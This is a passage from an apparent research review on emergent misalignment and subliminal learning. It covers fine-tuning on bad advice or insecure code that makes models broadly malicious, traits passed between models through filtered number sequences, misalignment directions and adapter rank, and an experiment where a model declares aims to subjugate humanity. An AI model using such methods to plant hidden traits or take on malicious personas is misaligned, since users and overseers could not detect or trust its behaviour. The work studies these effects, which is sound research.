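Whether a constraint is absolute also depends on which parameters training can change. If an adapter could move this model only along (1, 1, 0), every increase in code would raise advice by half as much. The constraint would be absolute for the adapter but only relative for the full model. Real LoRA adapters are less restrictive, but their rank still limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have.

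### Training a narrowly misaligned model

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a narrow solution to emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, with a subtly wrong answer and a correct answer to each. They fine-tuned models on the wrong answers and used the correct ones as a control. Every model trained on the wrong answers, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned.

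They then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only on the training topic. Mixing bad medical advice with good advice on a variety of other subjects did not work. What did work was a direct penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere:

L = L_topic + λ D_KL

Here L_topic is the usual loss on the bad advice, D_KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model learned the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

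The constraint in these models is therefore not absolute. The penalty works much like Conner's selection against the correlation in wild radish, because it acts against the behavior that would otherwise appear alongside the trained one. But training can compute the penalty only on a sample of prompts, so the narrow model might still misbehave on prompts unlike that sample, as Dubiński and colleagues' models did when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

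Soligo's group next compared the narrow and general solutions to find out why training prefers the general one. They used three measures:

- **Efficiency** is how far a solution reduces the training loss for a parameter change of a given size. The general solution reduced it more.
- **Stability** is how well a solution tolerates disturbance. When the researchers perturbed each solution, the training loss rose less for the general one.
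- **Significance** is how much a solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text, again for a parameter change of a given size. The general solution changed them more.

The general solution was more efficient because it fitted the bad advice itself better for the size of its parameter change. A relative constraint predicts this, since holding other behaviors fixed uses up part of the change. The result does not mean that the objective favored malicious answers on other subjects, which the training loss never scored. Stability could instead matter because gradient descent works with noisy batches, and a solution that tolerates disturbance is easier to stay in.

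These measures describe the two solutions after training. The researchers did not test whether the measures predict how a new model will generalize, and they acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that significance is still poorly defined.

Soligo and colleagues also proposed a specific overlap, a shared "misalignment direction" in the models' activations. They computed it for each model as the difference between its average activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing a single direction realigned models trained on different data.

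Drake and Eberstadt found less sharing in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make two unrelated directions look alike. After correcting for this, the similarity between the directions from risky financial advice and reckless sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity between any two datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and bad medical advice. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the insecure-code direction did not help. The directions thus seem to be partly specific to each dataset.

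Even a correctly identified overlap may be hard to exploit. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction while it trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had no such effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing the model harder toward misalignment.

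### Searching for a narrow solution without a penalty

If a narrow solution exists, a different route through training might reach it without a penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which can help a model leave one solution and settle in another.

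They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. On a test of 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. This was probably noise, because the largest gap was only about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behavior. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned.

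This is moderate evidence that ordinary training does not easily find a narrow solution. Every run started from the same parameters and used the same data, and the training curves tended to converge, so all 29 schedules may have reached the same solution. The result is also compatible with Soligo's narrow model, which fitted the training data less well than the general one and so would not have met Zhang's standard of equal or lower loss.

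Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic that a model can stay narrow without losing much of the skill it is trained on. They saved checkpoints while training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, this checkpoint had on average 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code. The lowest was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B. They could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

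The two studies used different measures of what early stopping sacrifices. A model can write insecure code nearly as often as it ever will while its training loss is still falling, so stopping early sacrifices some fit to the data that a test of skill doesn't measure. A checkpoint without significant misalignment may also have shifted already. Nadaf's log-probability margins had made nearly all of their predictable movement by step 20, well before a count of bad answers would necessarily show it. Early stopping is therefore an easy way to avoid visible misalignment, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned the task separately.

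Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict where misalignment will appear. They recorded the original model's activations on each test prompt, with no answer included, and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements alone explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. Results were similar when they used the pretrained model, before any instruction training.

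This fits a constraint explanation, in which the model's existing structure helps determine what narrow fine-tuning will disturb. It could also mean that some questions tend to get harmful answers whatever the model is trained on. Neither can be the whole explanation, because different datasets produced different patterns across the same questions. The activation results come from three combinations of model, training data and test questions, and all the models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

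### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, bad code and malicious advice are at least related in meaning. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, seems to be a purer case of a side effect of shared parameters, because a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data. In the experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a "teacher" model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model, then trains on about 10,000 of the remaining outputs without the system prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before.

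Cloud's group did not find this transfer between models that started from different random parameters. They also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change (summarized in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

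A simplified version shows why. Suppose teacher and student both start at θ₀, and a small training step moves the teacher to θ₀ + εu, making it fonder of cats. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on number prompts with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about εJu. If the student trains to match them under a squared-error loss, its first step is

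Δθ = ηε JᵀJu

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

u · Δθ = ηε ‖Ju‖²

which cannot be negative. If u was a gradient step toward liking cats, the student's step also makes it like cats more, unless Ju is zero. Nothing in the argument requires the prompts to concern cats. It does require a common starting point, because the derivatives and the teacher's change must refer to the same parameters.

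The theorem gives the direction of the effect but no minimum size, and ‖Ju‖² could be tiny. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in having a system prompt, since the two have identical parameters. The theorem would apply only if a small parameter change imitated the effect of the prompt.

One proposal for the specific overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features share some dimensions. In the toy models of *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), suppressing superposition suppressed subliminal learning, and more superposition made subliminal learning more effective. The evidence from a language model was weaker. Training on the teacher's numbers activated new features, but these were related to animals no more often than the features activated by control numbers.

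### Adapter rank and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. After training under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, one student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

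These results suggested that a restricted adapter could not learn the numbers without also learning the trait, while full fine-tuning had enough freedom to separate them. Lawrence Feng's reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), casts doubt on this reading. Nief's group had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need higher rates. When Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. All ranks acquired the trait from 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning approached their level as its data grew to a million.

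Two passes over 25,800 different examples worked better than 40 passes over the same 10,000, so variety mattered more than the number of training steps. This may be because the teacher's trait only rarely changes which number it generates next, and the student may need many such changes before only one trait fits them all. If so, the student partly infers the trait from the numbers, and subliminal learning is less purely a side effect than it first appears.

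More freedom can also make the trait easier to acquire. In another experiment, Feng trained a model on pairs of ordinary answers, selected because a system prompt expressing a love of owls would strengthen the teacher's preference between them. Transfer increased with rank in this experiment, and Feng has no explanation for the reversal.

Feng's results also reinforce the caution about early stopping. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the model's sampled answers hardly changed for the first thousand steps.

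### Students with different starting parameters

If subliminal learning required a shared starting point, that would be strong evidence that the overlap is an accident of one network's parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends this view, treating the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a trait into an arbitrary pattern of outputs. On this account, only a student with very similar internal structure can recover the trait from that pattern.

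Tang and colleagues found that transfer does not require the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. Most of the comparisons used Pythia, a family of small models with reproducible training. Some released versions that were supposed to have different starting parameters turned out to have the same ones, so the team trained new versions.

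| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

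Every row is well above chance. With different starting parameters and a different data order, for example, chance would rarely put more than about 2% of students above every control. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting parameters, although it is far stronger within a single model. This suggests that the overlap has a large source specific to each network and a small one shared by separately trained networks. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their language ability, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

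The common part may come from the pretraining text. Among OLMo models, 48% of students exceeded every control when only the pretraining text was the same, compared with 37% when only the starting parameters were the same. But the figure was also 37% when neither was the same, so this is weak evidence.

It is clearer that pretraining strengthens the overlap. At early checkpoints of Pythia-160M, teachers learned the animal preference almost perfectly but passed little of it to students from the same checkpoint. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining, so the random starting parameters alone cannot explain its strength.

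Number frequencies alone can also transfer some of the trait. Tang's group replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. Training on these sequences retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the student partly learns them directly rather than as a side effect. When one version of the method left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Some transfer within the same model remained, and it is the better candidate for a side effect of shared parameters.

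### Traits that transfer together

If each trait left an arbitrary pattern in the numbers, a student should have no particular tendency to acquire related traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this with 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colors. For each teacher trait z and possible answer z′, they measured

SL(z, z′) = E[log (p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q))]

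which is the average increase in the log-probability of answer z′ over ten questions q after training on the outputs of a teacher with trait z. This resembles a table of correlated responses in breeding, with the directly trained trait on the diagonal.

Related traits tended to rise together. When a teacher favored emerald, its student's preference for green could rise more than its preference for emerald. In all 30 combinations of model, trait category and training method, transfer to other traits was stronger within groups, such as shades of one color, than between groups. The pattern was similar across five models, with typical correlations between models of 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colors.

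The teacher's own trait gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if the 30 candidates were ranked at random. The numbers therefore carried information about the particular trait as well as about its group.

The clusters are better explained if these models learned similar relations between concepts from similar text, so that related traits have similar effects on the numbers. Unrelated accidents of each model's parameters would not group shades of green together in several model families. Zhao and Zhong also measured how a trait prompt changed the teacher's activations just before it wrote numbers, and added that change to an untrained student. The effect on the student's answers correlated with the pattern of subliminal transfer, which supports this explanation. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the traits and the training method. Zhao and Zhong studied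 only teachers and students that started from the same checkpoint, so it is not known whether the clusters survive transfer between different models.

### Changing the parameters and keeping the data

The work on subliminal learning suggests a general test of constraint explanations. Researchers can change the starting parameters, the adapter or the architecture while keeping the training data and objective the same, then check whether the behaviors are still correlated. If the correlation disappears while the model still learns the task, the data and objective were not enough to produce it, so something about the parameters must have contributed.

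A correlation that persists when the starting parameters change is harder to interpret than one that disappears. The objective may have favored both behaviors, or the data may have linked them. But the models could also have acquired the same overlap in parameters from similar pretraining text, in which case a constraint explanation would still be correct. Most of the evidence of this kind comes from small models, because changing the starting parameters of a pretrained model means repeating its pretraining.

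Drake and Eberstadt ran the adapter version of this test on emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning. The model trained with the adapter gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3% of the time. Among adapters, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning did teach the model the task, since in one run it wrote insecure code 9.9% of the time on a test of that skill, more than with any of the adapters.

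For insecure code in this model, the correlation depended heavily on how training could change the parameters. The researchers think a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious persona that the model already represents, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build the mechanism. The constraint is relative and becomes much tighter when the adapter is small.

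Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by contrast, still produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 24% in the 7-billion one. A limited adapter therefore cannot explain the broad misalignment that follows from this data. A low-rank adapter also does not always produce misalignment from insecure code. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

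Drake and Eberstadt also tested an idea close to Soligo's efficiency measure. If models learn general malice because it needs a smaller parameter change, penalizing large changes during full fine-tuning should make it more common. The penalty did not raise the rate of misaligned answers, which stayed between 0.12% and 1.12% at every penalty strength. This is only weak evidence against the efficiency account, because each setting was run once and the strongest penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

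Feng's reply to Nief shows that this kind of test can easily mislead, because each adapter needs its own learning rate and a method with more freedom may need more data before a correlation appears. Drake and Eberstadt tried several learning rates and up to three passes over the data, and full fine-tuning still produced almost no misalignment. But they always used the same 6,000 insecure-code examples, so full fine-tuning on a much larger set might produce more misalignment.

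### What a shared architecture can explain

Architecture can explain what all language models have in common. Nearly all use an output layer that converts a few thousand internal values into scores for many more tokens. The scores cannot all vary independently, so raising the score of one token also raises the scores of some others. Nief and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that subliminal learning works this way. Under that proposal, a preference for "owl" raises the probability of particular numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl".

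A feature that every model has cannot explain why models differ. Nief's group found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, even though it has the same kind of output layer. However, Zhao and Zhong found clusters of related traits in Llama 3.1 using changes in log-probability, so part of the difference may come from how sensitive the measurements were. The same problem arises for emergent misalignment, since Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models responded very differently to the same data and adapter settings.

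Only something that varies between the models can explain these differences. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the extra misalignment from insecure code. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, although this may only mean they are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

Models with the same architecture and size may still respond differently, so those two factors cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions, have the same design and 671 billion parameters each. On a ten-point alignment scale, insecure code lowered the instruction-trained model's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than secure code did in the two runs. For the base version, the differences were 1.3 and 2.3 points, and only the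 larger was statistically significant. The comparison is tentative because each model had only two runs, but if the gap is real, it must come from how the later training changed the parameters.

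## What counts as an artifact of how the data is structured

Researchers often call a correlated shift an artifact when they attribute it to the structure of the data, but the word covers three situations. The behaviors may go together in human writing, and the model may have learned this correctly. The fine-tuning examples may share an accidental feature, such as format or length, that affects the model independently of their content. Or the correlation may come from the measurement, such as how researchers phrased the test questions or how a judge model scored the answers.

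Only accidental features and measurement effects are artifacts in the ordinary sense, meaning that a better experiment would remove the result. If people who share software exploits also tend to give malicious advice, a model that connects the two has made no error, and its users will encounter the connection no matter how carefully researchers design their tests.

### Associations in human writing

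Models seem to learn quite accurately which personality traits people think go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with 77.4 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. They calculated how strongly each pair of traits correlated across characters. They then had the model act out both ends of each scale, recorded the difference in its activations, and calculated how similar these differences were for each pair of traits. Across 385 traits, the relationships in the ratings and those in the model correlated at 0.77. Naming well-known characters as examples in the prompts helped, but with trait words alone the correlation was still 0.64 on a smaller set of traits. The ratings record people's impressions of fiction, so the model may have learned a stereotype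 that doesn't hold for real people.

A model can also get the direction of an association right but exaggerate its strength. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models from seven developers the answers of 816 people to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations among the predictions followed the human pattern but were stronger. For Gemini 2.5, the slope relating predicted correlations to human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would typically become about 0.43. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models leave out the random error in people's answers, which weakens correlations in human data. Another possible reason is that all the predictions for a person came from the same 20 answers, which omit much of what makes that person's scores differ from one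 questionnaire to another.

Associations like these may influence what a model learns from narrow fine-tuning data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examined 20 training sets, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran each set through Qwen2.5-7B and measured how strongly its activations pointed in directions associated with particular traits. Within a subject, the dishonesty reading tended to rise with how wrong the data was, with a median correlation of 0.80, so the model already associated false statements with dishonesty. The readings were less reliable for comparing subjects. Across all 20 sets, the dishonesty reading correlated at only 0.05 with misalignment after fine-tuning, although the Machiavellianism reading correlated at 0.78.

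### Creating an association on purpose

These studies do not establish whether co-occurrence in text makes behaviors shift together, because the researchers did not control what the models had read. Hahm and colleagues controlled this by inventing three characters with two behaviors each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends.

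The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 documents about one of the characters, mixed with about as many words of ordinary web text, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Another model had written the documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviors, such as naming the owl as a favorite animal. Finally, they tested it for the other behavior with ten questions, sampling ten answers to each.

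The other behavior appeared in 0% of answers after training on the documents alone, and in 0% after fine-tuning without the documents. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and on whether the model was Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20B. When two other judge models rescored the same answers, the range was 25% to 93%. A model fine-tuned only to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to say that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

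The table shows further results for Qwen3.5-9B. A is the behavior that fine-tuning normally targeted, B is the character's other behavior, and C is a behavior that a separate set of documents paired with B.

| Character | A | B | B after training on a substitute for A | C after training on A | A after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacias | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 100% | 100% |
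| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Aims to conquer humanity | 0% (artificial intelligence), 10% (chemistry) | 71% | 97% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 0% (a teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) | 64% | 0% |

Training on a substitute for A rarely brought out B. For example, when the Ducky model learned to explain science like Mickey Mouse, it discouraged friendships in only 4% of answers. Training this model on A itself gave rates of 49% to 93%, so further fine-tuning alone does not explain B.

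Training also linked behaviors across documents. In the Ducky experiment, the researchers added 1,000 documents that paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents in the three experiments and found none that described A and C together.

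Training on B produced A for two of the characters but not for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, which discouraged friendships and were written in an ordinary voice, may have worked against the rubber-duck voice. If so, the two behaviors could still have overlapped, while the style of the answers directly trained the model away from the voice.

### How much the experiment establishes

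This is the closest to a controlled experiment on the data-structure explanation. The main comparison used two copies of a model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same loss, that differed only in whether they had been trained on the documents. The fine-tuning loss never scored answers about trees, so it cannot have favored acacias directly. The original parameters alone cannot explain the shift, because the copy without the documents did not show it. The documents must therefore have created the link. In terms of db/dt = Kp, they presumably changed the overlap between the behaviors and left the pressure unchanged, although Hahm's group did not measure gradients.

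Ordinary testing after the first stage would have missed the link because the model showed neither behavior. But a system prompt instructing the model to show A, without any second stage, brought out B in 45% to 56% of answers on average.

It is less clear how the model stores the link. The directions for A and B in its activations may overlap, so that steering it toward A also steers it toward B. The researchers tested this by removing the part of the A direction that pointed toward B before steering with it. B still appeared in as many as 60% to 80% of answers. These are the highest rates from many combinations of layer and steering strength, with ten answers for each, so they show that B can still emerge but not how strongly it usually does.

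The documents also spelled out how the paired behaviors were connected, which ordinary text seldom does so plainly. The instructions for writing the documents described a preference for owls and acacias as a marker of Acaciawl, and Quanquer's interest in quantum mechanics as a means to conquest. The Acaciawl instructions also included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the low rates after training on cats and eagles are partly what the documents described. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky contained no such rule about substitutes, so the low rates for those characters are better evidence that the links were specific.

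Another useful control would be to describe A and B in separate documents about different characters. If fine-tuning on A still brought out B, familiarity with B would be enough even without co-occurrence. The substitute experiments make this unlikely for Ducky and Quanquer, since those models had also been trained on text about B and rarely showed it. It is uncertain how far the result extends to real pretraining, because about half the words in the first stage concerned a single character.

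### The format of the fine-tuning data

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also affect a model through features that have little to do with the data's subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a prompt's similarity to the training data predicts emergent misalignment. For 822 real chat prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

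This is good evidence that misalignment spreads unevenly and that its pattern depends on the data. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged harm over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also used the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, though the pattern held across many layers. The prompts closest to the three advice datasets tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and could account for part of the correlation with those datasets. This explanation is less likely for insecure code, where closer prompts were not clearly more open-ended.

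Li and colleagues tested format directly by rewriting the training examples. They turned questions about health into requests for a Python function that returned the same bad advice, and turned insecure code into answers to requests for coding advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Similarity to the test questions can explain only part of this result. The standard test questions resemble conversation more than code, so rewriting advice as code should weaken the effect. By the same reasoning, rewriting code as advice should have strengthened the effect, but the researchers report that this also weakened it.

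The rewriting may also have changed more than the format. In one original example, the assistant silently writes code that checks web addresses too loosely. In the advice version, it points out the loose check and tells the user that tightening it is unnecessary. Writing a function that returns bad medical advice may also imply less intent to harm than giving that advice to a patient. The effect of format therefore overlaps with that of the framing controls described earlier, where changing the request changed what the answers implied. Part of the 52.5% may not be the effect of a surface feature.

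Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a request's subject from its task. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and fine-tuned a model on bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment usually spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For instance, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was likely to be a bad tutor in finance too. This is compatible with the format results, but the task is a substantial part of a request, so its influence need not be an artifact.

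Format also affected the misalignment directions inside models. Soligo's group had disagreed with Drake and Eberstadt about how similar these directions are across datasets. Li and colleagues found high similarity only between datasets in a conversational format. In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and unpopular tastes had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The medical-advice direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code, and −0.12 with the direction from unpopular tastes rewritten as code.

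They then tried using one dataset's direction to repair a model trained on another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead increased it to 15.28%. A single misalignment direction therefore cannot account for emergent misalignment in all these models, though a more complicated shared mechanism is still possible.

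### Distance and the persona account

Li and colleagues use the distance results to argue against the persona account, in which narrow fine-tuning brings out a malicious character the model already represents. They made four models behave badly in three ways: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. In each case, they measured distance from the insecure code. On a broader set of 2,000 prompts, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 with the evil system prompt, and +0.43 with the examples.

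These results count against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model act as the same evil character everywhere. They are weaker evidence against a persona that appears more strongly on prompts resembling the training data. The prompted models had never trained on insecure code, so there was little reason to expect their behavior to depend on how closely a prompt resembled that code. The averages also hide large differences between models. With the evil system prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in an Olmo model to +0.69 in a Gemma model.

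### Response length

Response length is a clearer example of an artifact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on financial advice. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The first phase produced broad misalignment. In the second, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of it, and the model then stayed aligned even when training returned to the risky answers.

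Researchers concluded that differences in answer length explained much of a model's apparent rapid realignment. A few safe examples had seemed to give the model lasting protection against misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

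Rao and colleagues did not test why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples may simply have provided more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned a long, cautious style that the short risky answers did not fully displace. Either explanation would affect conclusions about how easily training can reverse misalignment. But the misalignment remained after the correction, and they do not claim that emergent misalignment is unreal.

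Length probably matters less in some other experiments. Askin and colleagues also found that aligned examples reversed misalignment broadly, usually bringing it close to zero even when the aligned examples involved a different task. Their experiment covered many more combinations of subject and task, which is some reason to think that broad realignment is not limited to one pair of financial datasets. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that the length of a bad example poorly predicted how much misalignment it caused. This does not contradict the financial result, which depended on a difference in length between safe and risky answers.

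Researchers have also linked the style of training text to a model's personality, but on weaker evidence. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained 11 versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal documents and technical forums, and gave each a personality questionnaire. They claim that text with more commands makes a model more extraverted. But across the 11 models, command frequency and extraversion scores have a correlation of about −0.3. The scores ranged only from 2.91 to 3.16, and the text sources differed in subject as well as style, so the study gives little support for a causal link.

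### Test questions and judges

The choice of test questions can change the apparent size of a shift. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful answer, and prompts with more room tended to produce more misalignment after fine-tuning. For example, an open question about a risky investment allows plausible but harmful advice, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves little room for it. A model could therefore seem narrowly misaligned just because the other test prompts left little room for harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the raw format of Betley and colleagues' original questions almost always produced the most misaligned answers.

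Even irrelevant changes to a question can affect how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions, making 200 versions in all, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The average harm scores for different versions of a question had a spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A version's distance from the training data barely predicted whether it would produce more harmful answers. Comparing two models on only one wording of each question could therefore be misleading.

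Harmless training data can also produce a misalignment rate that looks meaningful. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on aesthetic or scatological preferences and tested them with the standard eight questions and cutoffs. It counted 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers as misaligned, respectively, similar to the 4.01% that another study reported for harmful code. The paper interprets this as emergent misalignment from harmless data. But the test may count a few percent of answers as misaligned after almost any unusual fine-tuning, so a low rate is hard to interpret without a matched control.

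A judge model can introduce correlations between the scores it gives. Teachers who think highly of an essay's style may also overrate its argument, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this effect in 12 judge models that scored several qualities of the same essays. After accounting for each essay's general quality, the scores for separate qualities still had an average correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If a judge shows the same effect when scoring deception and sycophancy, some of the measured correlation between those behaviors will come from the judge.

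A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter for Domingues and colleagues, who found that one dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation in eight bad behaviors. If eight measures vary equally and every pair has a correlation of r, the largest dimension accounts for a share of

(1 + 7r)/8

of the variation. A halo of 0.264 would produce a share of about 36%, and even the largest halo in the essay study would produce only 55%. The halo effect alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless it is much stronger for harmful answers than for essays. The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues released includes a more direct check. It can compare the probabilities a model gives to an aligned and a misaligned response, which requires no judge, but their study used only written answers.

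Judges can also be inaccurate without favoring a particular correlation. In the distance experiments, the judge's scores correlated at about 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers, which leaves considerable disagreement about individual answers. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Judge error was less of a problem for Hahm's group, because judges can easily tell whether an answer names the acacia as a favorite tree.

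The wording of a questionnaire may create part of the correlation between answers. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* used language models to find the three questions most similar in meaning to each question in two human questionnaires. In 95% of cases for a depression and anxiety questionnaire, and 82% for a personality one, those three included the question whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the original. This does not make the correlations false, because similar questions may measure the same trait. But if fine-tuning on some questionnaire items changes a model's answers to others, as in the "dark triad" experiments, researchers need tests with different wording before they can conclude that a broad trait has changed.

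### The comparison with linkage disequilibrium

A correlation that comes from the structure of the data resembles linkage disequilibrium, in which genes become associated without a shared mechanism. In Hahm and colleagues' documents, owls and a fondness for acacias go together only because the researchers wrote the instructions that way. They could have broken the association by giving the behaviors to different characters, much as random mating separates unlinked genes.

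The comparison fails once a model has trained on the text. The model stores what it has learned in parameters that it also uses for other behaviors, so traits that are associated in the documents without sharing a mechanism can come to share one in the model. The association then behaves more like pleiotropy. In the second stage of the experiment, fine-tuning on examples about owls still brought out the preference for acacias, even though the examples contained nothing about acacias.

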